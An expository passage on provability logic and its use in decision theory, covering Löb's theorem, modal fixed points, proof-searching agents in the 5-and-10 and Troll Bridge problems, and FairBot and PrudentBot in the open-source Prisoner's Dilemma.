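GL's two rules are necessitation and modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). Introspection follows from its axioms and these rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, so a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of GL.

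### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable if it is provably equivalent to □H, the statement that H is provable. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which is true but unprovable. Henkin's sentence resembles the truth-teller, and it seems that H could equally be provable and true or unprovable and false.

Löb's answer, published in 1955, was that H is provable. He showed more generally that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence B equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". Every line below is a theorem of PA.

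1. □P → P. (Assumption)
2. B ↔ (□B → P). (Diagonal lemma)
3. □B → □(□B → P). (Line 2, necessitation and distribution)
4. □B → (□□B → □P). (Line 3, distribution)
5. □B → □□B. (Introspection)
6. □B → □P. (Lines 4 and 5)
7. □B → P. (Lines 6 and 1)
8. B. (Lines 7 and 2)
9. □B. (Line 8, necessitation)
10. P. (Lines 7 and 9)

The last four lines repeat the end of Curry's argument, with □ in place of the truth predicate. The two proofs differ in how they reach line 7. In Curry's argument, we suppose that the sentence is true and use release to infer the sentence itself. Here we cannot infer B from □B, so we have to stay inside the provability operator, and we get only as far as □P in line 6. Getting from □P to P requires the assumption in line 1. Without it, the proof stops at line 6, which is harmless. PA avoids Curry's paradox because it proves □P → P only for sentences P that it proves anyway.

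*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences about what the agent knows or believes. In the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it knows. With self-referential sentences added, Löb's proof applies with □ read as "the agent knows that". Line 1 of the proof, □P → P, holds for every P, so every P follows. In place of this guarantee of truth, the standard logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction. That is line 1 with ⊥ for P, so the proof delivers ⊥. Ahrenbach argues that logicians should give up one of these axioms, because an agent with human-like reasoning can understand self-referential sentences. A decision rule cannot avoid the problem simply by replacing "provable" with "known".

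### The fixed-point theorem

Let A(p) be a formula of GL in which every mention of p stands inside a □, such as ¬□p or □(p → q). In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that the equation

p ↔ A(p)

then has a solution that does not mention p, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. An algorithm can compute the solution from A. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the same uniqueness for sentences of PA, including those that GL has no means of expressing.

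This is the *modal fixed-point theorem*, and self-reference that meets its condition is called *guarded*. We can use Löb's theorem to show why this condition makes the solution unique. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q).

1. □(p ↔ q) → (A(p) ↔ A(q)). If p and q are provably equivalent, we can exchange them inside any □, and A contains them nowhere else.
2. □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). (Line 1 and the two equations)
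3. p ↔ q. (Line 2, Löb's theorem)

Line 1 fails without the guard. For instance, if A(p) is p, replacing p with q in A requires that p and q have the same truth value, which is what we were trying to prove.

| Equation | Solution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | any provable truth, such as 1 = 1 |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | PA is inconsistent |

Löb's theorem gives the middle solution, since the equation contains □p → p. Substituting ¬□⊥ for p in the top equation shows that its solution is correct if □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The right-to-left direction is Gödel's second theorem, which says that a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The bottom equation is equivalent to the top one, since negating both sides of p ↔ ¬□p and writing q for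 ¬p gives q ↔ □¬q.

### Finding the solution by machine

We can also find these solutions by filling in a table. We use a chain of *worlds* numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a world is just an assignment of truth values to sentences. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" work as usual within each world. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every world with a lower number.

For p ↔ ¬□p the calculation runs as follows.

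- World 0 has no worlds below it, so □p is true there by default. Then ¬□p is false, and so is p.
- At world 1, □p is false because p is false at world 0. So p is true.
- At world 2, □p is still false because of world 0, so p is true again. The same holds at every higher world.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| p, if p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true |
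| p, if p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true |
| p, if p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false |

The last row matches □⊥, and the row for p ↔ ¬□p is its opposite, as the theorem requires. If a sentence has no undetermined letters, the values in its row eventually settle on the sentence's truth value in arithmetic, provided that PA proves no falsehoods. So the solution of p ↔ ¬□p is true, and the solution of p ↔ □¬p is false.

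The unguarded equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution even at world 0, because p would have to differ from itself there. Either truth value of p satisfies p ↔ p at every world.

### Rules that act on proofs about their own output

The program contrary() had no possible output. A guarded version, which looks for a proof about its output, has one:

```
define guarded_contrary():
    if PA proves "guarded_contrary() returns 10", return 5
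    otherwise, return 10
```

If p is the statement that this program returns 10, its code gives p ↔ ¬□p. The theorem gives the solution ¬□⊥, so the program returns 10 as long as PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot use PA to prove that it returns 10.

The same change fixes choose(), which could return either bill. Suppose it returns 10 when PA proves that it returns 10, and 5 otherwise. Its equation is then p ↔ □p, where p is the statement that it returns 10, and by Löb's theorem it returns 10.

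An ordinary computer cannot run either program as written, because a search through infinitely many proofs never reaches the line that begins "otherwise" if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating an agent as a formula of arithmetic, whose truth or falsity stands for the action. Alternatively, the program can stop after checking all proofs up to some fixed length. guarded_contrary() then finds no proof and returns 10. PA can now prove this by tracing the whole search, but that proof is too long for the search to have included it. A program with such a limit always has an output, so we need Löb's theorem to predict which output it will be. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplies a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and speed.

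Only the agent's rule needs the guard, so the environment may depend directly on the action. The post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* considers an agent that acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies a good outcome. Its rule is a ↔ □(a → o), where a means "the agent acts" and o means "the outcome is good". Suppose the outcome is good exactly when the agent does not act, or o ↔ ¬a. The rule becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a because a → ¬a is equivalent to ¬a. This is the last of the three equations above, so the agent does not act and the outcome is good. If instead the outcome is good exactly when the agent acts, the rule becomes a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the agent acts.

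A comment on the post generalises this to the rule that the environment may run the agent, but the agent must reason about the environment without running it.

### How the guard differs from levels and grounding

The guard lets a rule mention its own output, and lets two rules mention each other's, as long as each mention is inside a □. A hierarchy of levels in the style of Russell or Tarski does not allow this. Barasz and colleagues use levels only when they let an agent also consider how its opponent would treat third parties. They require the third parties to be simpler than the agent itself, and compare this requirement to Russell's theory of types.

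Guarded sentences are closer to Kripke's grounded ones. The value of a □ sentence at a world depends only on lower worlds, and there are none below world 0, so the evaluation always has somewhere to start. Henkin's sentence therefore has a value, although the truth-teller, which looks just as circular, has none in Kripke's smallest fixed point. Programming theorists use a similar device in guarded recursion, with an operator pronounced "later" in place of □. *Löb's theorem*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, points out that the two operators obey different laws, because whatever holds now also holds later, but a true sentence may be unprovable.

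The guard also has limits, because "provable" does not mean the same as "true". The program guarded_contrary() returns 10 only because its condition concerns what PA proves and not what the program actually does. This method does not help a rule that must respond to its actual output. The guard also excludes some harmless rules, such as the one that checks its own output and then returns 5 whatever it finds.

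### A unique output can be a bad one

Suppose we reverse the guarded version of choose(), so that it returns 5 if PA proves that it returns 5, and 10 otherwise. By Löb's theorem, it returns 5. The original choose() favored neither bill, and whether a guarded version returns 10 or 5 depends only on which of those outputs it tests for provability. Barasz and colleagues observe a similar asymmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperates if it can prove its opponent cooperates ends up cooperating with itself, although mutual defection seemed equally consistent.

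Barasz and colleagues show that no guarded rule can do at least as well as all the others against every opponent. If two agents with guarded rules ever act differently towards another such agent, then there is an agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. Their paper leaves open whether some weaker standard of optimality would work.

The theorem also covers only rules that GL can express, which excludes rules that generalise over all programs, such as cooperating only with opponents that no program can exploit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the straightforward extension of GL to "all" and "some" lacks the fixed-point property, and no reasonable set of axioms captures everything that PA can prove about provability in the richer language.

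Even within GL, a rule's unique output can depend on a spurious proof. Such a proof validly shows that if the agent takes a certain action, the outcome is bad, but this conclusion is true only because the agent finds the proof and so does not take the action.

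## Agents that choose by proving what each action would bring

An agent can also use provability to compare its actions. For each action it looks for a proof of the utility that would follow, and then it takes the action with the best provable result. Vladimir Slepnev described a rule of this kind in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should compare the possible outputs of its own algorithm, wherever that algorithm happens to run. Without a safeguard that Slepnev included, the rule is:

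```
define A():
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

U() is the environment, a program that runs the agent A() and returns a utility, and A() has access to the code of both. No ordinary program can always determine whether a proof exists, so Slepnev gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it to check whether programs that search for proofs stop. An earlier version of the rule searched for proofs only up to a fixed length, but nothing in the decision problem determines what that length should be.

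### Newcomb's problem in code

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a program, with 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

```
define U():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return opaque if A() = 1, otherwise transparent + opaque
```

The program calls A() once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. If A() = 1, both calls return 1, so PA can prove "A() = 1 → U() = 1000000" from the code of U() alone, and likewise "A() = 2 → U() = 1000". An agent that acts on these two proofs takes one box and gets the million. Nobody has to tell the agent that the predictor runs a copy of it. If we rewrite U() so that the copy is hard to recognise, the agent still takes one box, as long as PA can prove the old and new versions equivalent.

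### The $5 and $10 problem

The arrow in "A() = a → U() = u" is weaker than the "if" people use when deliberating. A sentence P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent does not take action a, then "A() = a → U() = u" is true for every u. So an agent that can prove it will not take an action can prove anything about what the action would bring.

Suppose that U() returns 5 if the agent takes a $5 bill and 10 if it takes a $10 bill. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes an agent, A(), that looks for a proof that the $5 is better. Let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The agent returns 5 if PA proves S, and 10 otherwise. Every line below is a theorem of PA.

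1. □S → A() = 5. (The agent's code)
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5. (The environment's code)
3. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). (If the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false)
4. □S → S. (Lines 1 to 3)
5. S. (Line 4, Löb's theorem)

The agent therefore finds a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, and takes the $5. The statement PA proved, "A() = 10 → U() = 0", is true because the agent does not take the $10. The proof is spurious, since its conclusion holds only because the agent acts on it. Without the utilities, the rule is the same as the guarded version of choose() that returns 5 if PA proves that it returns 5.

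### How the failure depends on search order

That agent searches only for proofs that favor taking the $5. Slepnev's rule accepts any provable utility for each action, and PA also proves the correct sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 10", so the choice depends on which proof the agent finds first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) marks the steps of the derivation that rely on the order of the proofs. In those steps, PA must infer from "there is a proof that the $10 yields 0" that "the agent finds that proof before the correct one", which it can do only if it can establish the agent's search order. If PA could always take these steps, the same argument with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

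Benson-Tilsen analyses an agent with finitely many actions and a halting oracle to find out when the failure occurs. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order that it knows, and records the first one that PA can prove would result from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The analysis assumes that the utility depends only on the agent's action, and that PA can prove the correct utility of each action.

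For each action, such an agent always records either the correct utility or the first one on its list. If PA proves a wrong utility for an action as well as the correct one, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. It therefore proves every sentence about the action's utility, including the one the agent checks first. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first utility it tries for the better action is lower than both the true utility of the worse action and the first utility it tries for the worse action.

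| First utility tried for the $5 | First utility tried for the $10 | What the agent finds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | a spurious proof that the $10 yields 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 5 | a spurious proof that the $5 yields 0 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | only correct proofs | $10 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason.

A badly behaved proof searcher can also lead an agent to choose a worse action even when every proof it supplies is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this problem, separates the agent from a program Q that supplies it with proofs. If Q's proof validly shows that some action yields u and that no other action yields more, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. The environment gives 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else.

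Q looks for a proof of one sentence, X: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". Q's only flaw is that it ignores all other proofs. If Q finds a proof of X, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true because its "if" part is false. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q gives this proof to the agent, which takes action 1.

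The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the environment performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A correct proof has to trace that calculation, whereas the spurious proof can skip it. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

Slepnev objected to screening out spurious proofs by their length, for instance by rejecting a proof of P → Q whenever there is a shorter proof that P is false. He argued that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

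### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy, which Slepnev adopted, adds a step at the beginning:

```
define A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

Under the *chicken rule*, the agent takes any action that it can prove it will not take. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, as with guarded_contrary(), which returns 5 if PA proves that it returns 10. The name comes from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe".

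In Newcomb's problem, suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields $42. Since one action cannot yield both $42 and $1,000,000, PA could prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so this never happens, and the agent finds only the correct utilities. The same reasoning shows that the agent gets the $10 bill. The chicken rule, the program's first step, never triggers an action, but the argument depends on it. PA cannot carry out this argument, because it cannot establish its own soundness.

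Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same protection by starting every list with a utility higher than any it could obtain, as in the last row of the table. If PA ruled out some action, the agent would record the impossible utility for it. The agent would then choose an action with that record, even though PA had ruled it out. Among agents of this design, only those that start every list with either such an impossible utility or the highest possible one are guaranteed to take the best action, whatever utility each action yields.

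Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also does not help if there is some action for which PA cannot prove any utility. Slepnev's agent then gives up, and he warns that this often happens in games where the players' positions are not symmetrical.

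### Searching from the best outcome downwards

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, present a version that needs no separate chicken rule:

```
define A():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o", return a
    return a default action
```

Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves that taking a leads to the best outcome, because it can prove that taking a leads to any outcome. The search therefore ends at the best outcome, and the agent returns either a or another action with a proof of the best outcome. It cannot return a, because PA is sound, so it returns the other action and gets the best outcome. Therefore, either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA rules out no action and none of the proofs the agent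 finds are vacuous.

When this agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, it first looks for a proof that some action brings 11, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It finds none, because the two copies always act alike. It then looks for a proof that some action brings 10, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

Written in provability logic, this guarded rule has exactly one output, and researchers call it *modal UDT*.

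The method is less reliable for evaluating another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low", in an environment that gives a payoff of 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". PA proves that the program does not return "medium", and hence that "medium" would yield 3. If the search reaches "medium" before "high", it identifies "medium" as the program's best action. Modal UDT avoids this mistake about its own actions only because its output depends on the search.

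### Random errors and altered copies

The false antecedent would do no harm if the agent always had some chance of taking each action. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the agent should assume a small probability of acting at random. It could then calculate the average outcome of taking the $10, even if it is almost certain to take the $5.

In Newcomb's problem, however, U() runs the agent twice. Suppose the agent would normally take both boxes, and that each run independently has a 1% chance of returning "one box" by mistake. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.01, whatever the second run returns. One box is worth $10,000 on average and both are worth $11,000, so the agent prefers both. If it would normally take one box, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000, and it still prefers both. Independent errors therefore make the agent choose as causal decision theory would.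 Making the errors the same in both runs would avoid this, but whoever sets up the problem would then have to identify the agent's copies for it. Slepnev objected that such correlated errors are unrealistic in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent instead consider altered copies of itself, each of which takes one of the possible actions at once, and pick the action whose copy provably does best. This solves the problem of the two bills because the agent now reasons about a program that does take the $10. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the original program, altering the copy that chooses does not change the prediction, so taking both boxes again looks $1,000 better. Benson-Tilsen decides against a similar simplification because the proof search is meant to let agents recognise other copies of themselves by deduction.

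### Evil decision problems

Even if an agent finds only genuine proofs, no modal decision rule is best in every problem. Let T be any such rule, and consider a problem in which an agent chooses between left and right:

```
define U():
    if the agent does what T would do in this problem, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The definition is circular, but T is guarded, so it has a definite action here. An agent that follows T gets 5. If T's action is "left", an agent that always goes right gets 10. Every modal rule has such an *evil* problem, in which it does worse than a trivial rule.

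The problem is fair in the sense that the payoff depends only on what the agent does. If T goes left, the environment pays any agent 5 for going left and 10 for going right. Whether T has made a mistake depends on what we compare it with. Other programs do better, but if T itself had returned "right", it seems the environment would have paid 5 for "right".

Modal UDT does have a weaker guarantee. For any problem that is provably fair in this sense, modal UDT chooses the best action if we add the right finite set of true axioms to PA. With suitable axioms, for example, the agent can work out what the version based on PA alone would do in its evil problem and do the opposite, although this stronger agent has an evil problem of its own.

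In some problems the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Suppose a safe action yields 5. A risky action yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0. A program that always takes the risky action gets 10, because PA is sound and cannot prove that the program does otherwise. Modal UDT takes the safe action and gets 5.

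This happens because of how the agent evaluates an action it does not take. To prove what the risky action leads to, PA must in effect cover every scenario its axioms allow in which the agent takes that action. In reality the agent plays safe, so all these scenarios are deviant, and the axioms permit them only because PA cannot prove its own consistency. In each of them there is a supposed proof that the agent does not take the risky action, and the agent takes the action because of that proof, just as under the chicken rule. The risky action pays 0 under exactly this condition, so PA proves that the risky action pays 0. The agent has then found one definite outcome for each action and has no sign of a problem.

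### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a similar problem that has become a standard test, and Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

```
define U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
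    if A() = cross and PA is consistent, return 10
    if A() = stay, return 0
```

The agent searches from the best outcome downwards and considers crossing before staying. Write c for "the agent crosses". PA can prove the following.

1. Suppose □(c → U() = −10), and suppose c.
2. □(c → U() = 10) or □(c → U() = 0). (The agent's code: it crosses only if it finds one of these proofs, since a proof that staying yields 0 ends the search)
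3. □¬c. (Lines 1 and 2, since the utility cannot have two values)
4. □c. (By line 3, PA proves c → U() = 10, and it can check that this makes the agent cross)
5. PA is inconsistent. (Lines 3 and 4)
6. U() = −10. (Line 5 and the environment's code)
7. □(c → U() = −10) → (c → U() = −10). (Lines 1 to 6)
8. c → U() = −10. (Line 7, Löb's theorem)

The agent thus proves that crossing leads to −10 and staying leads to 0, so it stays. But PA is consistent, so a program that simply crossed would get 10.

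One reader objected that the proof depends on details such as the agent's default action. Demski replied that an agent's good sense should not depend on such a detail, and that we can adjust the troll to suit the altered agent.

### The dispute over refusing to cross

Demski does not blame this agent for staying, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its logic is consistent. He objects that the agent is sure the bridge would explode when it should be uncertain. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He compares this with a standard objection to evidential decision theory, the *smoking lesion*, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may still refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

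Some readers of the post defended the agent. One pointed out that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. Proving that would amount to proving its own consistency, so its logic would have to be inconsistent, and the bridge would explode. Another argued that this inference is right for an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge, but wrong for the agent to use while deciding.

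Demski supports the second view with a chess example. A player sees that exposing the queen would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move, reasoning that only bad players expose their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate. It may be sensible to expect more bad moves after a bad one, but this move is bad only if the player bungles what follows, and the only reason to expect bungling is that the player made the move.

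The defence seems adequate for an agent that demands proof, and Demski comes close to conceding this, but it is much weaker for an agent that can take risks. In his probabilistic version of the problem, the agent is certain of whatever its logic proves. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, a form of the chicken rule, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

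Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has a lower expected utility than staying, so the agent could cross only through that clause, and the bridge would explode. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore stays, no matter how likely it initially thought its logic was to be consistent. It would stay even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing increased it by 10. No sensible weighing of risks gives that result, so the probabilistic version is the better evidence of a mistake.

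Making the agent occasionally cross at random, so that it learns from experience, does not help if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski argues that even a logical inductor, an algorithm that learns probabilities for mathematical statements, could cross safely many times and then never cross again once it found the proof. But an agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning will cross if it expects at the start that crossing is good, and its experience will confirm the expectation.

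All these versions use some form of the chicken rule. Agents with the rule fail at Troll Bridge, but dropping it would leave them open to spurious proofs like the one about the $10 bill. Demski considers such proofs much more common than troll bridges. He leaves open whether we need a different defence against them or should accept that some problems are too hard.

### Proposed answers

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers loosening the link between an agent's beliefs and its proofs, for example by having the agent stay less than fully certain of what it has proved. This can block the derivation, but he finds it unprincipled, because tightening that link normally improves an agent's beliefs, while here tightening it would make the agent's decisions worse.

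Demski prefers to separate the utility the agent expects given that it crosses from the utility it expects if it were to cross, which the probabilistic agent treats as the same quantity. He argues that a bettor could exploit any agent for which the two differ in practice. But they may differ under a supposition. If the agent is supposed to have proved that crossing yields −10, the first quantity is −10, while the second can still be 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, not because of the zero-probability clause, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The supposed proof would therefore not make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem would not apply. Since the agent never obtains the proof, both quantities can remain at 10.

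This would get the agent across the bridge while it still accepted everything it could prove. The approach still lacks a theory that makes the two quantities agree in real situations without forcing them to agree under every supposition, and Demski had not constructed one in 2021. More recent work on updateless agents, such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), uses expected utility instead of proof search, but it addresses a different question, whether agents keep their properties over time.

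## Decision rules that read each other's code

A decision rule can refer to itself indirectly, through another agent's rule. If agent A's rule mentions agent B's output and B's rule mentions A's, then each output depends on itself. Researchers study such pairs mostly in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before it acts.

One obvious way to predict a program is to run it:

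```
define MirrorBot(opponent):
    run opponent on the code of MirrorBot
    return whatever it returns
```

MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. But two MirrorBots playing each other never finish, because each run starts another. If *a* and *b* are their actions, the code requires *a* = *b* and *b* = *a*. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this, just as both bills satisfied the equation for choose(). Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues proposed searching for the pairs of actions that satisfy such requirements, but Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting pairs of programs have several solutions or none.

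A program can escape the loop by running its opponent against something simpler, which amounts to using levels. TitForTatBot, for example, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. But an opponent may treat CooperateBot better than it treats TitForTatBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes such an opponent, OBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

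### Cooperation between exact copies

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the field's central concept, *program equilibrium*, in 2004. It is a pair of programs that read each other's code, where neither owner could gain by switching to a different program. His example is a program, now usually called CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used above, two CliqueBots get 10 each. If one owner submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, even though defecting is always better in the ordinary game. Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

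CliqueBot only compares texts, so its self-reference is harmless. But it defects against a copy of itself with one added comment, or against the same program in another programming language. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

### Two FairBots

Barasz and colleagues study a program that works this out for itself. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates when it plays Y", and FB for FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

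FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

No opponent can exploit FairBot, since PA is sound: if FairBot has a proof that the opponent cooperates, the opponent cooperates.

Suppose two FairBots come from different programmers, so that neither is a copy of the other. Let A mean that one of them cooperates and B that the other does, and let ∧ mean "and". PA proves every line below. (Slepnev first found the result.)

1. A ↔ □B, and B ↔ □A. (The programs' code)
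2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). (Anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each one)
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). (Lines 1 and 2)
4. A ∧ B. (Line 3, Löb's theorem)

The two programs can use different formal systems. They still cooperate if one system assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent, because the proof uses only what the two systems share. Neither program assumes that the other reasons as it does, which distinguishes the result from Hofstadter's argument that rational players will cooperate because they reason alike. Gaifman objects to arguments of that kind.

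### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 10 when it could have got 11 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated into something worse but did not, so with suitable payoffs it counts as a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

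Their improved program, PrudentBot, adds a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the rule is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. It cooperates with DefectBot, so the required statement is false, and PA cannot prove it because PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 11.

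Against FairBot, PA proves the following.

1. FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB). (FairBot's code)
2. FB(DB) ↔ □⊥. (DefectBot never cooperates, so DB(FB) is provably false)
3. □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)). (Line 2, necessitation)
4. PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). (PrudentBot's code and line 3)
5. FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). (FairBot's code)
6. PB(FB) ∧ FB(PB). (Lines 4 and 5, by the argument for two FairBots)

So the two programs cooperate. We can check both outcomes with the chain of worlds used earlier for guarded equations. PrudentBot's formula for CooperateBot simplifies to □□⊥.

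| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

PrudentBot's rule needs the condition "if PA is consistent". Without it, PA would have to prove outright that FairBot defects against DefectBot. By line 2, this is the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot.

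PrudentBot also needs the test against a third program. Suppose a guarded rule depends only on how the opponent acts toward the rule itself, and PA proves that the rule cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the rule, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The opponent's action appears in the rule only inside a □, where provably equivalent statements are interchangeable, so the rule must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

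### Why no program is best

TrollBot is a simple example of why no guarded rule can be best against every opponent. It cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so a program that sensibly defects against DefectBot does badly against TrollBot.

Barasz and colleagues describe another obstacle, which does not depend on an arguably perverse program like TrollBot. Programs in the WaitFairBot family resemble FairBot, except that proving their cooperation requires assuming that PA is consistent, that PA remains consistent with this assumption added, and so on through a long series. Any guarded rule relies on a fixed number of such assumptions, so if it defects against DefectBot, it cannot reach mutual cooperation with any member of the family whose series is long enough.

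It is also unclear which opponents a rule should be judged against. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No guarded rule can exploit JustBot, because guarded rules cannot distinguish it from FairBot. But an ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else.

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, but they have not formalized this claim. In games with several attractive outcomes, programs like FairBot also have to settle on which one to aim for, a bargaining problem that the proofs do not solve.

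### Proofs of limited length

Real versions of FairBot and PrudentBot have to limit the length of the proofs they search, so they need the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters in some formal system S, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose S proves

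for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is the length allowed for the proof. Then there is some threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

The theorem requires S to express every computable function, to allow abbreviations, and to write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does. It also limits the length of proofs for introspection, the step from □P to □□P. If P has a proof of k characters, S must be able to prove that fact in at most E(k) characters, for some function E. The allowance f(k) must grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k.

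The logarithm appears because the main argument is a single proof that covers every k, and applying it to a particular k takes only a little more than writing down k. A large enough limit on proof length therefore leaves plenty of room, even after the extra length that introspection requires.

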